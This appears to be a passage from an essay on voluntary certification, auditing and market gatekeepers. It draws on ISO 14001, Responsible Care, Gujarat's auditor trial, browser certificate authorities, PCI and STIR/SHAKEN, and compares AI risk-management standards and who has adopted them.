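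That inference is plausible. Facilities with a middling compliance record were more likely to certify than those that always complied or never did, perhaps because they had the most to gain from a better reputation. But the correction works best with a factor that affects whether a facility certifies and has no other effect on its compliance. Potoski and Prakash used the facility's emissions in 1995 and 1996, arguing that American air rules mostly prescribe equipment and paperwork instead of how much a facility may emit. A heavy polluter may, however, have more complicated permits and so more ways to break them. They report that the result holds without assuming that emissions have no other effect on compliance, but the correction then depends on the unmeasured factors following a bell curve. They also report that simpler models linked certification to better compliance.

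Time out of compliance is a legal status, which a factory can improve by fixing its paperwork. Prakash and Potoski's later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, reports that ISO 14001 members also pollute less on average, though the value of the standard's reputation varies with the policy and economic setting.

### ISO 9001, growth and injuries

ISO 9001 is a useful comparison because most of its benefits should go to the firm and its customers. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) matched firms in California that adopted the standard with similar firms that did not, for a sample of nearly 1,000. It paired firms by propensity score, the estimated probability that a firm with given characteristics will adopt. Firms adopted the standard in only 0.6 per cent of the yearly observations used for matching, according to the paper's online appendix.

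The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among surviving firms, sales, employment, payroll and average earnings grew faster at the adopters. The effect on safety was much weaker. According to the working-paper version of *Quality Management and Job Quality*, injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not fall.

Matching accounts only for differences that the researchers can measure. For example, a firm that has just won a large contract may certify because the new customer requires it, but the firm would have grown anyway. Even so, the pattern fits a standard that firms adopt for their own benefit. ISO 9001 is not designed to prevent injuries, so the small change in injury rates does not mean the standard failed, but it does suggest that better general management improves safety only modestly.

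### Responsible Care, a standard without auditors

The American chemical industry's trade association started its Responsible Care programme in 1989, after a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In polls, most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so each firm's reputation depended on the conduct of the others.

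*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that all members of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Like ISO 14001, the codes set no level of performance. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association did not require outside verification and had never expelled a member for falling short.

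King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's reported toxic emissions by how dangerous each chemical was, then compared the total with that expected for a facility of its size and line of business. Firms that joined Responsible Care were larger and better known than the rest. They also polluted more than was typical for their line of business, and they tended to work in more polluting lines.

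After joining the programme, members improved no faster than non-members and possibly more slowly. The table shows the difference in yearly improvement between members and non-members from 1990 to 1996, in standard deviations of relative emissions. A negative number means members improved less.

| Comparison | Members minus non-members | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | −0.045 | 0.014 |
| Firms, each compared with itself over time | −0.070 | 0.040 |
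| Facilities | −0.021 | 0.008 |
| Facilities, each compared with itself over time | −0.009 | 0.021 |

The estimates that compare each firm or facility with itself over time are not statistically significant. They rely only on the few firms or facilities that joined or left during the years studied, so they provide little evidence about the founding members.

Emissions fell by nearly half across the industry over the decade. After 1990, the annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to the firms that had not joined. It may also have acted as a "smoke screen", since outsiders had trouble telling which members were putting the programme into practice.

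Members may have reported their emissions more honestly than others, which would have made them look dirtier than they were in 1990. The codes also cover more than emissions, and King and Lenox did not measure accidents or worker injuries. The case against Responsible Care is therefore that it did not speed up pollution cuts among its members. That is still a serious failing in a programme meant to restore trust in the industry's environmental record.

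The industry later changed the programme. In *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002), an industry representative replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) quotes King as saying that, according to a federal government report, the research directly helped improve the programme.

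### Certified on paper

A firm can pass an outside audit without following the standard. Boiral (2007) studied nine organisations with ISO 14001 certificates and found a gap between what managers said about the system and what people did. Organisation scholars call this symbolic adoption, or "decoupling", in which a firm gets certified for its reputation but leaves its daily work mostly unchanged.

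Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, compared facilities by how well they had implemented ISO 14001 and found that the quality of implementation affected environmental performance. The certificate is therefore a poor signal, because outsiders see the same document whether a facility has implemented the standard thoroughly or barely at all. Yin and Schmeidler, in *Why Do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?*, also think that uneven implementation may explain why certified facilities get different results.

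Decoupling can be common even when certification has an effect on average. Suppose ISO 14001 reduces non-compliance by 50 days a year at certified factories that follow it and has no effect at those that do not. If the average reduction were 25 days, half of the certified factories would not be following the standard.

Customer pressure appears to separate the two groups. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) found that ISO-certified firms in China chose how far to comply based on what their customers wanted, whether customers checked, what penalties they expected from customers, and what they were capable of. So a buyer who inspects the factory will probably get better compliance than one who only asks for a certificate.

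### An experiment with the auditors

The weak point in most certification is that the firm chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor who fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient competitor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor.

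Since 1996 Gujarat had required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Under the existing rules, auditors needed a new licence every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their licence for a false report. Yet plants in the trial's control group paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, considerably less than it would have cost to measure most plants' pollution properly, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

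The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half carried on as before. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
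- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings matched those of the engineers.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of "within the limit" results in audits over engineers' readings, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

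Under the old system, auditors reported 93 per cent of plants as meeting the dust limit, while the engineers found that 59 per cent exceeded it. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, where a plant would look compliant without attracting attention. The reform cut false passes by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the scheme.

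These results fit the five-firm game, in which a fine had to exceed 3 divided by the chance of catching a firm that had not adopted the standard. Assuming that all their errors favoured the plant, auditors reported roughly 35 per cent of violations under the old system and 86 per cent under the new one. Better auditing can therefore substitute for a much larger fine, since the fine would have to exceed about 8.6 with the old auditors but only about 3.5 with the new ones.

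Plants in the reformed system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the control group (standard error 0.10), mainly because they released less into the water. A few extremely dirty plants in the control group account for part of this difference, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

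The reason is that Gujarat's regulator punished extreme violations far more often than small ones. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70 per cent of cases. When pollution was just above the limit, it did so in fewer than 10 per cent. The dirtiest plants therefore had the most to fear from an accurate audit, and only they cleaned up.

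The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher fees without checks would let auditors pocket the extra money. Checks alone would leave plants free to pick a lenient auditor, and random assignment alone would not help if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus had an effect, since reported pollution at plants in the reformed group jumped when the bonus began, but the researchers did not randomize its timing.

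Duflo and colleagues estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, though they stress that the figures are far from definitive. They also warn that the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors if the reform had run longer.

For AI, random assignment and central payment look feasible. They may be more necessary than in Gujarat, because an auditor with only five possible clients risks losing a large share of its business if it displeases one. The second reading is harder to copy, because an engineer can return to a chimney and measure the dust again, while honest experts may disagree about whether a developer's tests and risk plan were adequate.

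### Why the studies disagree

The studies seem to disagree partly because they measured different things. ISO 9001 could help a firm grow without doing much for its workers' safety, and a factory could comply with its permits more often without emitting less. But this can't explain all of the disagreement, since Prakash and Potoski found lower pollution among ISO 14001 members while King and Lenox found no benefit from Responsible Care on much the same measure.

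The most obvious difference between the two programmes is that outside auditors normally check firms under ISO 14001, whereas firms in Responsible Care assessed themselves at the time. Potoski and Prakash think the audits helped prevent shirking, and King and Lenox concluded that industry self-regulation probably needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". This reading is reasonable, but it rests on comparing two programmes that also differed in other ways. Chemical companies had to adopt Responsible Care to stay in their trade association, so some may have joined for the association's other services and had little interest in the codes.

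The Gujarat trial seems to be evidence for the opposite, since the outside auditors under the old system there were very unreliable. I think the stakes explain much of this.

An ISO 14001 auditor certifies procedures, so a polluting factory can pass an honest audit if its paperwork and plan are in order. In Gujarat, an honest report could lead the regulator to cut off a plant's electricity, which gave the plant a strong reason to pay for a false one.

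Selection also limits how far a government that wants to make certification compulsory can rely on studies of voluntary certificates. The firms in those studies chose to certify, and many presumably expected to gain from it. A mandate would bring in firms that had seen no reason to certify, and they would have the least reason to do more than the paperwork. Failing an audit would also have more serious consequences, so firms would put more pressure on any auditor they can replace.

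## Cases where safety rules became a condition of access

The value of an ISO 14001 certificate depends on how regulators and customers treat it, and a factory without one can still sell its goods. A safety standard has much more force when whoever controls a market or network excludes those who don't meet it. The prospect of exclusion can make a costly standard worth adopting even for a firm that gains nothing from safety itself.

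### How a gatekeeper changes the payoffs

In the five-firm game, each developer was 3 better off ignoring the safety standard. Suppose all five sell through one app store, access to it is worth 40 to each of them, and the store removes any firm it catches ignoring the standard. If it catches one offender in ten, a firm that ignores the standard gains 3 but loses 4 on average, so all five adopt the standard. A fine of 40 would have the same effect, but a government would have to pass a law, prove the offence and collect the money, while the store only has to stop dealing with the firm. In Cihon's account, a polluter can come to favour cooperation if an institution can enforce the rule and creates benefits that it can withhold from defectors.

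This works only under four conditions. The gatekeeper has to control something firms can't easily get elsewhere, because exclusion from one store does a firm little harm if another of the same size admits everybody. The gatekeeper also has to be able to tell who complies. If the store caught only one offender in twenty, the expected loss would fall to 2 and ignoring the standard would be profitable again. Firms have to believe that the gatekeeper would really exclude them, which is doubtful if it would lose much of its own business by doing so. Finally, the gatekeeper needs a motive to enforce the standard, and a store that takes a commission on every sale and suffers none of the harm has little reason to look for offenders.

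No single organisation could disconnect networks that failed to validate source addresses. Website security has a similar weakest-link problem, but a handful of companies can exclude offenders.

### Browsers and certificate authorities

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that the site's encryption key belongs to that web address. Organisations called certificate authorities issue certificates, and the browser accepts one only if it traces back to an authority on a list of trusted "roots" kept by the maker of the browser or operating system. *Characterizing the Root Landscape of Certificate Transparency Logs* (Korzhitskii and Carlsson, 2020) reports that each list typically holds hundreds of roots, any of which can vouch for any address. *TLS in the wild* (2015) points out that one compromised authority is therefore enough to compromise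 the whole system. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued a false certificate for Google, and somebody used it to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

The rules for certificate authorities are the Baseline Requirements of the CA/Browser Forum, where the authorities and browser makers both vote. An authority must check that whoever requests a certificate controls the domain, for example by sending an email to an address at that domain. *TLS in the wild* cites earlier research that found some authorities had neglected even this check.

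Certificate authorities hire outside auditors every year, but browser makers also have a check that doesn't depend on those auditors. After several authorities wrongly issued certificates, Google began to enforce Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs where anyone can add certificates but nobody can delete them. A bank can search the logs for certificates it never ordered, and researchers can search them for mistakes. The logs are much harder to manipulate than a report by an auditor whom the authority pays.

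The logs don't reveal every failure, however. Authorities must also check a record in which the owner of a web address can name the authorities allowed to issue certificates for it. *A Call to Reconsider Certification Authority Authorization (CAA)* (2024) concludes that this safeguard's design prevents proper auditing. The owner can change the record at any time, so someone who later finds a suspicious certificate can't simply look up what the record contained on the day of issue.

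A certificate authority that breaks a browser's rules can be removed from the browser's list of trusted authorities. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google cited a pattern of compliance failures, broken promises to improve and no measurable progress after public incident reports. Chrome users visiting a site with a certificate that either authority issued after 31 July 2025 would see a full-page warning. Older certificates would keep working until they expired.

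The exception for existing certificates makes the threat more credible. If Chrome had blocked them all at once, its users would have lost access to many legitimate sites and might have blamed the browser. The phased method gave site owners time to switch to another authority. Google used a gradual approach against a much larger authority, Symantec, in 2017 and 2018, and Symantec sold its certificate business during the dispute. So even a leading authority couldn't assume it was too big to remove.

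Compliance seems to have improved, at least in ways that software can measure. In *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild*, Kumar and colleagues (2018) ran an automated checker over certificates that browsers trusted and found errors in 0.02 per cent of those from 2017, a far smaller share than in 2012. Most of these errors were mechanical, though, and a correctly formatted certificate can still go to an impostor. Much of the improvement came from a few large authorities that consistently issued correct certificates, while many small ones kept making mistakes. The study can't show how much of the improvement was due to the threat of removal and how much to the spread of automated issuance.

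### Card networks and merchants

When thieves use card numbers that a shop stored carelessly, much of the loss falls on the banks that issued the cards, partly because American law limits a credit card holder's liability for fraudulent charges to $50. The banks and card networks therefore have a strong motive to make shops more careful. In 2004 Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies agreed on a common rulebook, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, usually called PCI. For example, a shop may not keep a card's security code after a sale goes through, and must encrypt card numbers sent over public networks.

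Visa has no contract with most merchants, so it enforces its security rules through the banks that process their card payments. If a merchant breaks the rules, Visa can penalise the bank, which passes the cost on to the merchant under their contract. As a last resort, the bank can stop processing the merchant's card payments, which few merchants could survive. The largest merchants need a yearly assessment, usually by an outside assessor, while most small ones assess themselves with a questionnaire.

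In late 2007 Visa began charging banks $5,000 to $25,000 a month for each large American merchant that had not shown compliance. By the end of that year it reported that more than three-quarters of the largest merchants complied. The fines were useful because cutting off a supermarket chain would also have cost Visa a lot of business.

The best-known enforcement case also shows the weakness of the PCI assessment. Heartland, an American processor of card payments for merchants, passed its assessment in 2008. In January 2009 it disclosed that intruders had stolen card data from its systems, and prosecutors later put the number of cards at about 130 million. Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant companies in March and restored it within a couple of months, after a new assessment. Visa's chief risk officer argued that no company had yet been found fully compliant at the time of a breach.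 That may have been true, but investigators who search a large company after a theft will nearly always find some lapse, so this defence makes it hard for any breach to count against the standard.

Passing once a year is also easier than staying compliant. Verizon, which sells PCI assessments, found that the share of organisations fully compliant at an interim check fell from 55 per cent in 2016 to 28 per cent in 2019, then recovered to 43 per cent in 2020. The standard's effect on theft is harder to estimate because nearly every merchant that takes cards is subject to it, so researchers have no obvious comparison group.

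### Phone companies and caller identity

Phone networks traditionally displayed whatever number the caller's equipment supplied, so a fraudster could ring thousands of people with a recorded message and make their bank's number appear. In 2019 the US Congress directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to make phone companies adopt STIR/SHAKEN, a standard for authenticating callers, by June 2021. Engineers at the IETF and ATIS had already written the specifications. Just and Latzer (2004), in *Self- and Co-Regulation in the Mediamatics Sector*, call this kind of arrangement co-regulation, meaning self-regulation with a legal basis.

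FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) explains how it works. The company that puts a call onto the network attaches a digitally signed statement containing one of three grades:

- A means that the company knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number.
- B means that it knows the customer but has not verified the number.
- C means that it can't vouch for the caller, for example because the call came from abroad.

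The company that delivers the call verifies the signature and can use the grade to decide whether to block the call or label it as spam. The signature proves which company vouched for the call, but it does not prove that the company told the truth.

To sign calls, a phone company needs a certificate, which it can get only with a token issued under the rules of an industry body, the STI-GA. It must also file a plan for preventing illegal calls in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database. According to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), the database held more than 11,000 filings in July 2026, and a phone company may accept calls directly only from companies in it. Removal therefore cuts a company off from the American phone network.

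The FCC has used this power on a large scale. In December 2024 it ordered 2,411 companies to correct their filings or explain why they should not be removed. In August 2025 it announced that it had removed more than 1,200 of them (FCC, 2025). Companies must also answer within 24 hours when investigators try to trace a suspicious call to its source. *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (Keith, 2026) reported that on 13 November 2026 the agency removed eight companies that had ignored several such requests, and gave other phone companies two days to block their calls. That brought removals since January 2025 to more than 1,400.

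The industry's own token system has excluded far fewer companies for misconduct. STI-GA (2026) reports that only seven companies lost their tokens in 2025 after the FCC deleted their filings, while 99 lost them for not paying fees. Seven is low partly because the industry body could match only 52 of the more than 2,000 companies on the FCC's list to possible token holders. Some had a second filing under another name, and others quickly filed again. The FCC now requires removed companies to get its approval before they refile, but a determined owner can try again with a new company.

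A more basic problem is that phone companies can give calls false grades. In January 2024 a political consultant sent New Hampshire voters a recorded message in an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 of these calls, although the number they displayed was false. Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance that the customer was entitled to use the numbers. Lingo later agreed to pay a $1 million penalty.

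Data from call-screening companies suggest that such errors are common. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) found that the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 71 per cent of the calls they signed. The grades still carry some information, since robocalls made up 1.6 per cent of calls with an A and 7.8 per cent of those with a C. An A from an unknown company is therefore a weak sign of honesty.

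Many calls carry no usable signature. Only 54.8 per cent of calls to TransNexus's customers arrived signed, the highest share it had recorded. TNS (2026) puts the signed share of traffic between companies at about 85 per cent for the seven largest carriers and about 20 per cent for the rest. According to *Robocalls* (2026), the system can't fully authenticate calls that start abroad or pass through older circuits, and robocallers have adapted to this.

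Counts of robocalls don't show a clear effect either. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) reports 5.5 billion in October 2022, more than a year after the first deadline. By October 2025 the monthly figure was just under 3.8 billion, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025). Enterprise Security Tech's *Robocalls Dip in February 2026* (2026) gives a similar number for February, 14 per cent lower than a year earlier. The decline began after April 2025, months before the FCC's mass removals, so the removals don't explain why it began. YouMail's counts also include legitimate automated calls, such as appointment reminders.

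The carriers where illegal calls originate have a financial incentive to let them through. Numeracle, a firm that verifies callers' identities, told the FCC that originating carriers earn money from "traffic volume, not traffic integrity". A carrier that refuses a suspicious customer loses revenue, while the people protected from the calls are mostly other carriers' customers. In May 2026 the FCC proposed requiring phone companies to investigate the companies that send them calls, monitor their traffic and cut off likely sources of illegal calls. One analysis submitted to the agency attributed 80 per cent of illegal calls to 25 carriers, so cutting off a small number of companies could prevent many illegal calls if offenders can't easily return.

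### CE marking and the rules of trade

Safety rules can be a condition of market access even when products don't have to work with those of other makers. The EU, for example, does not allow toys or pacemakers on its market without CE marking, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European requirements. For most products, the manufacturer does the assessment itself, keeps a technical file and applies the mark. Riskier products, such as implants, need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a government. National authorities can inspect goods, order recalls and ban sales. The EU's AI Act extends this system to high-risk AI.

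As with ISO 14001, a manufacturer's paperwork could pass the audit for CE marking even when its product was dangerous. The French company PIP made CE-marked breast implants but for years filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone. The notified body, TÜV Rheinland, audited PIP's quality system and announced its visits in advance, so PIP could hide the evidence. French regulators stopped sales in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the devices, though it had to act on signs of a problem.

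Online shopping has opened another gap, because foreign sellers can send parcels straight to customers. Toy Industries of Europe, a trade association of established toymakers, bought more than 100 toys from third-party sellers on online marketplaces and reported in 2024 that 80 per cent broke EU safety rules. The sample was small and the association's members compete with these sellers, but the result fits the general pattern that a condition of access protects people only if sellers cannot bypass it.

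Governments that make safety rules a condition of access have a reason to base them on international standards. Under the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, a country's rule is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it pursues a legitimate aim, such as safety, and follows a relevant international standard. A country that writes its own requirements has less protection. Cihon notes that the agreement also covers existing regulations, so a government may have to defend a law that predates the standard. Peru, for example, successfully challenged an EU rule that reserved the name "sardines" for a single species, because an international food standard allowed the name for other species too.

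Companies can then spread a requirement further. A multinational that must meet a standard in one large market may find it cheaper to meet it everywhere, and it has a reason to lobby for the same burden on its competitors. Cihon gives the example of DuPont, which lobbied for a global ban on ozone-depleting chemicals after American rules restricted them.

These trade rules would help much less with AI research. They cover products and the processes used to make them, not a laboratory's conduct during fundamental research. Scholars disagree about whether they cover purely digital products. They also don't oblige a country to regulate.

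### Who could refuse access to AI developers

These cases can't show how often somebody with the power to exclude will use it for safety, and they may make it look more common than it is. People write about the access rules that exist, while an attempt that fails at the drafting stage may leave almost no record. For example, the anti-spoofing filter that cloud companies reportedly resisted is known only from an anecdote.

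Several parties do control things that AI developers need.

| Possible gatekeeper | What it controls | What it could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Computing power | Who the customer is and roughly how much computing it uses | Some developers have their own data centres |
| App store | Distribution on phones | The app's behaviour and what it tells users | Users can reach the same model through a website |
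| Large customer | Revenue | Test reports, security and contract terms | Cares mainly about its own losses |
| Insurer | Cover for losses | Audits, past incidents and safety procedures | Can refuse to cover AI at all |
| Government buyer | Public contracts | Whatever it writes into the contract | Its aims may change with its politics |

Cloud providers come closest to the browser makers' position, because developers need vast computing power and few companies can supply it. But a provider can't easily see what a customer is doing with that power. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said that it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. The case shows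 that a provider can act against even an important customer, but Microsoft needed journalists to find the problem. To check a developer's safety testing, a provider would probably have to demand a report from an outside auditor, which would bring the usual difficulties with auditors.

App stores can check what an app does on a phone much more easily than how a developer trained the model behind it. In November 2025 Apple changed its App Store rules so that an app must tell users where it shares their personal data, including with other companies' AI, and get their permission first. This privacy rule is useful and Apple can plausibly check compliance, but it doesn't make developers test for dangerous capabilities.

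Insurers have a better motive, since they pay when something goes wrong. In July 2025 the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched a standard for AI agents, with audits and insurance for companies that meet it. But insurers can protect themselves by refusing to cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, began offering clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. If a developer can operate without insurance, such an exclusion puts no pressure on it to be safe. Even a willing insurer will limit how much it pays, so it has little reason to care about harm beyond that limit, just as a developer has little reason to care about harm beyond what would bankrupt it.

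Governments could ask the most of AI companies when buying from them, including records of tests that outsiders don't normally see. According to Cihon, public buyers in EU countries must already draw on European or international standards where these exist. But governments may also use their buying power for purposes other than safety. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Contracts were to make suppliers pay for removing their models if the government ended the contract over non-compliance. Guidance in December gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The order combined a requirement, a contract term and a penalty, much as a safety advocate might wish, but its main target was political bias.

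These parties have little control over a model that anyone can download and run privately. They could still pressure its developer before release, while the developer needs computing power and customers.

### Gatekeepers with rivals to exclude

A company that decides who may enter a market can write its safety rules to suit itself. Google runs its own certificate authority, so when Chrome stops trusting another authority, a competitor of Google loses business. Other authorities therefore have reason to want to see the evidence behind such decisions, though Google did not necessarily act unfairly against Chunghwa Telecom or Netlock, whose failures were a matter of public record.

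In March 2025 France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million over how it made apps ask users for permission to track them. The authority accepted that protecting privacy was a legitimate aim, but found Apple's method neither necessary nor proportionate, and especially damaging to smaller app publishers. A rule can thus protect users and hurt competitors at once, and regulators may need years to work out whether the harm was avoidable.

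The danger is greater in AI because the obvious gatekeepers, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, rent computing power to AI developers but also build models themselves and have invested in some of the leading developers. If one of them refused on safety grounds to host a rival, outsiders would struggle to tell caution from self-interest. A gatekeeper might also be lenient with a developer it owns shares in, which would be worse for safety and attract fewer complaints.

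Public rules and a right of appeal would help with the first problem. Certificate authorities vote on the Baseline Requirements that browsers enforce, and discuss failures in public. A phone company that loses its token can appeal to the FCC, although the agency reported in May 2026 that none had done so. An AI developer that lost its cloud contract would have to rely on the contract's terms and competition law, and could fall far behind its rivals before a court decided the case.

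## Evidence on the adoption of AI risk management standards

A cloud provider or insurer that wanted to hold AI developers to a safety standard would first have to choose among several. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) describes a patchwork of overlapping demands from standards bodies, industry consortia and governments. For companies that build AI models, the main instruments are an ISO standard, a US government framework, the EU's AI Act with its harmonised standards, an EU code of practice, and the safety frameworks developers write for themselves.

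### What each instrument asks for before release

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a process standard for organisations that build or use AI. In *ISO/IEC 42001*, the Estonian standards body EVS calls it the first international standard for AI management systems. The consultancy KPMG (2025) says such a system helps an organisation define who is responsible for AI, assess risks, manage data quality and monitor AI systems throughout their life. An annex lists 38 controls, and an organisation may leave some out if it justifies the omission in writing.

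The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. It is voluntary, and there is no official certificate for following it.

The AI Act is binding law and imposes the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Harmonised standards are meant to spell out in detail how to meet those duties. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice to help developers of these models comply. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most capable models.

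Frontier safety frameworks are documents in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023.

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the developer must assess the risks against criteria it has chosen, consider the effects on individuals and society, decide how to treat each risk, and keep records. If its own criteria allow the release, it can go ahead and keep its certificate. Under the NIST framework, the developer would make a similar assessment and then decide whether to deploy the model, but NIST does not set a limit on acceptable risk.

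The high-risk rules would apply only if somebody sold the model for a listed use. A company that turned it into a recruitment tool would have to test the tool before sale, against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. These tests would cover problems such as errors and discrimination, but probably not the model's hacking skills.

The EU's code of practice requires the developer to assess four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer defines levels of risk, releases the model only if it finds the risk acceptable, and sends a report to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A frontier safety framework may include much the same tests, but the developer can rewrite the framework.

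| Instrument | Before release, the developer | Who decides what risk is acceptable | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Assesses and treats risks, and keeps records | The developer | An auditor, if the developer wants a certificate |
| NIST framework | Measures risks and decides whether to proceed | The developer | Nobody |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Tests against thresholds fixed in advance | The developer, within legal limits | Usually the developer, with national authorities able to step in |
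| EU code of practice | Assesses four named risks and reports on them | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision | The AI Office |
| Frontier safety framework | Tests for the capabilities it has listed | The developer | Mostly the developer |

The developer sets the acceptable level of risk in every row of the table. The limit on current leakage from a heart monitor is the same for every manufacturer, so an inspector can measure the current and compare it with the limit. An inspector of AI developers first has to judge whether each company chose a sensible limit.

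### Who has adopted them

ISO's annual survey first included ISO/IEC 42001 certificates in its count for the end of 2025, so it can't yet show a trend. *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), from Global ACI, the international association of accreditation bodies, reports more than 3.28 million certificates across all the standards it covers.

| Standard | Valid certificates, 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|
| ISO 9001 (quality) | 1,611,729 |
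| ISO 14001 (environment) | 739,390 |
| ISO 45001 (workplace safety) | 599,532 |
| All others together, including ISO/IEC 42001 | About 330,000 |

The AI standard therefore accounts for at most about a tenth of the total. Its real share is probably far smaller, because the last row also includes ISO 27001, the much older information security standard.

The companies that have certificates mostly present them as a way to reassure customers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was the first major cloud provider to announce one, in November 2024, and passed its first follow-up audit a year later with no findings. It says the certificate gives customers further assurance about its commitment to responsible AI. Airship (2026), which sells software for customer communications, announced that its certificate would help clients "streamline procurement". These are advertisements, but they are decent evidence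 of what the companies expect a certificate to do for them, and that matches the main reason suppliers gave for getting older ISO certificates.

A certificate may cover less than a reader would assume. Amazon's applies to four named services, including Bedrock, where customers can use models built by other companies. As with ISO 14001, the audit assesses the management system, so a customer learns little from a clean audit about how dangerous those models are. Anthropic, which builds frontier models, got its certificate in January 2025. Both certificates predate ISO/IEC 42006, the special rules for auditors that ISO (2025) published in July 2025. Until then, certification bodies used general rules for auditing management systems.

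*Trust in AI* (2025), by the British standards body BSI, surveyed more than 850 business leaders in eight countries in February 2025 and again in August. Only about a quarter said their organisation had an AI governance programme, and fewer than a third said it had a formal process for assessing AI risks. BSI sells certification, so it gains from publicising such gaps. The low figures may also reflect how little AI some of these firms use. EVS notes that only 20 per cent of EU enterprises used AI in 2025.

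Nobody keeps a register of firms that follow the NIST framework. One reason to follow it is legal protection. A 2025 Texas law, for example, gives companies a defence in some cases if they substantially comply with NIST's guidance on generative AI. A firm that relies on this defence has a reason to keep good records, but it need not show them to anyone until the state takes action against it.

The code of practice had 26 signatories by the start of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to other parts, especially those on copyright. No Chinese developer had signed.

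Signing the code is weak evidence that a company will accept burdens for the public's benefit, because the Act binds companies whether they sign or not. Signing also gives a company a clearer way to show compliance, while one that refuses has to persuade the AI Office that its own method is as good. Safety commitments are not necessarily the hardest for a company to accept, since xAI evidently found the copyright commitments harder.

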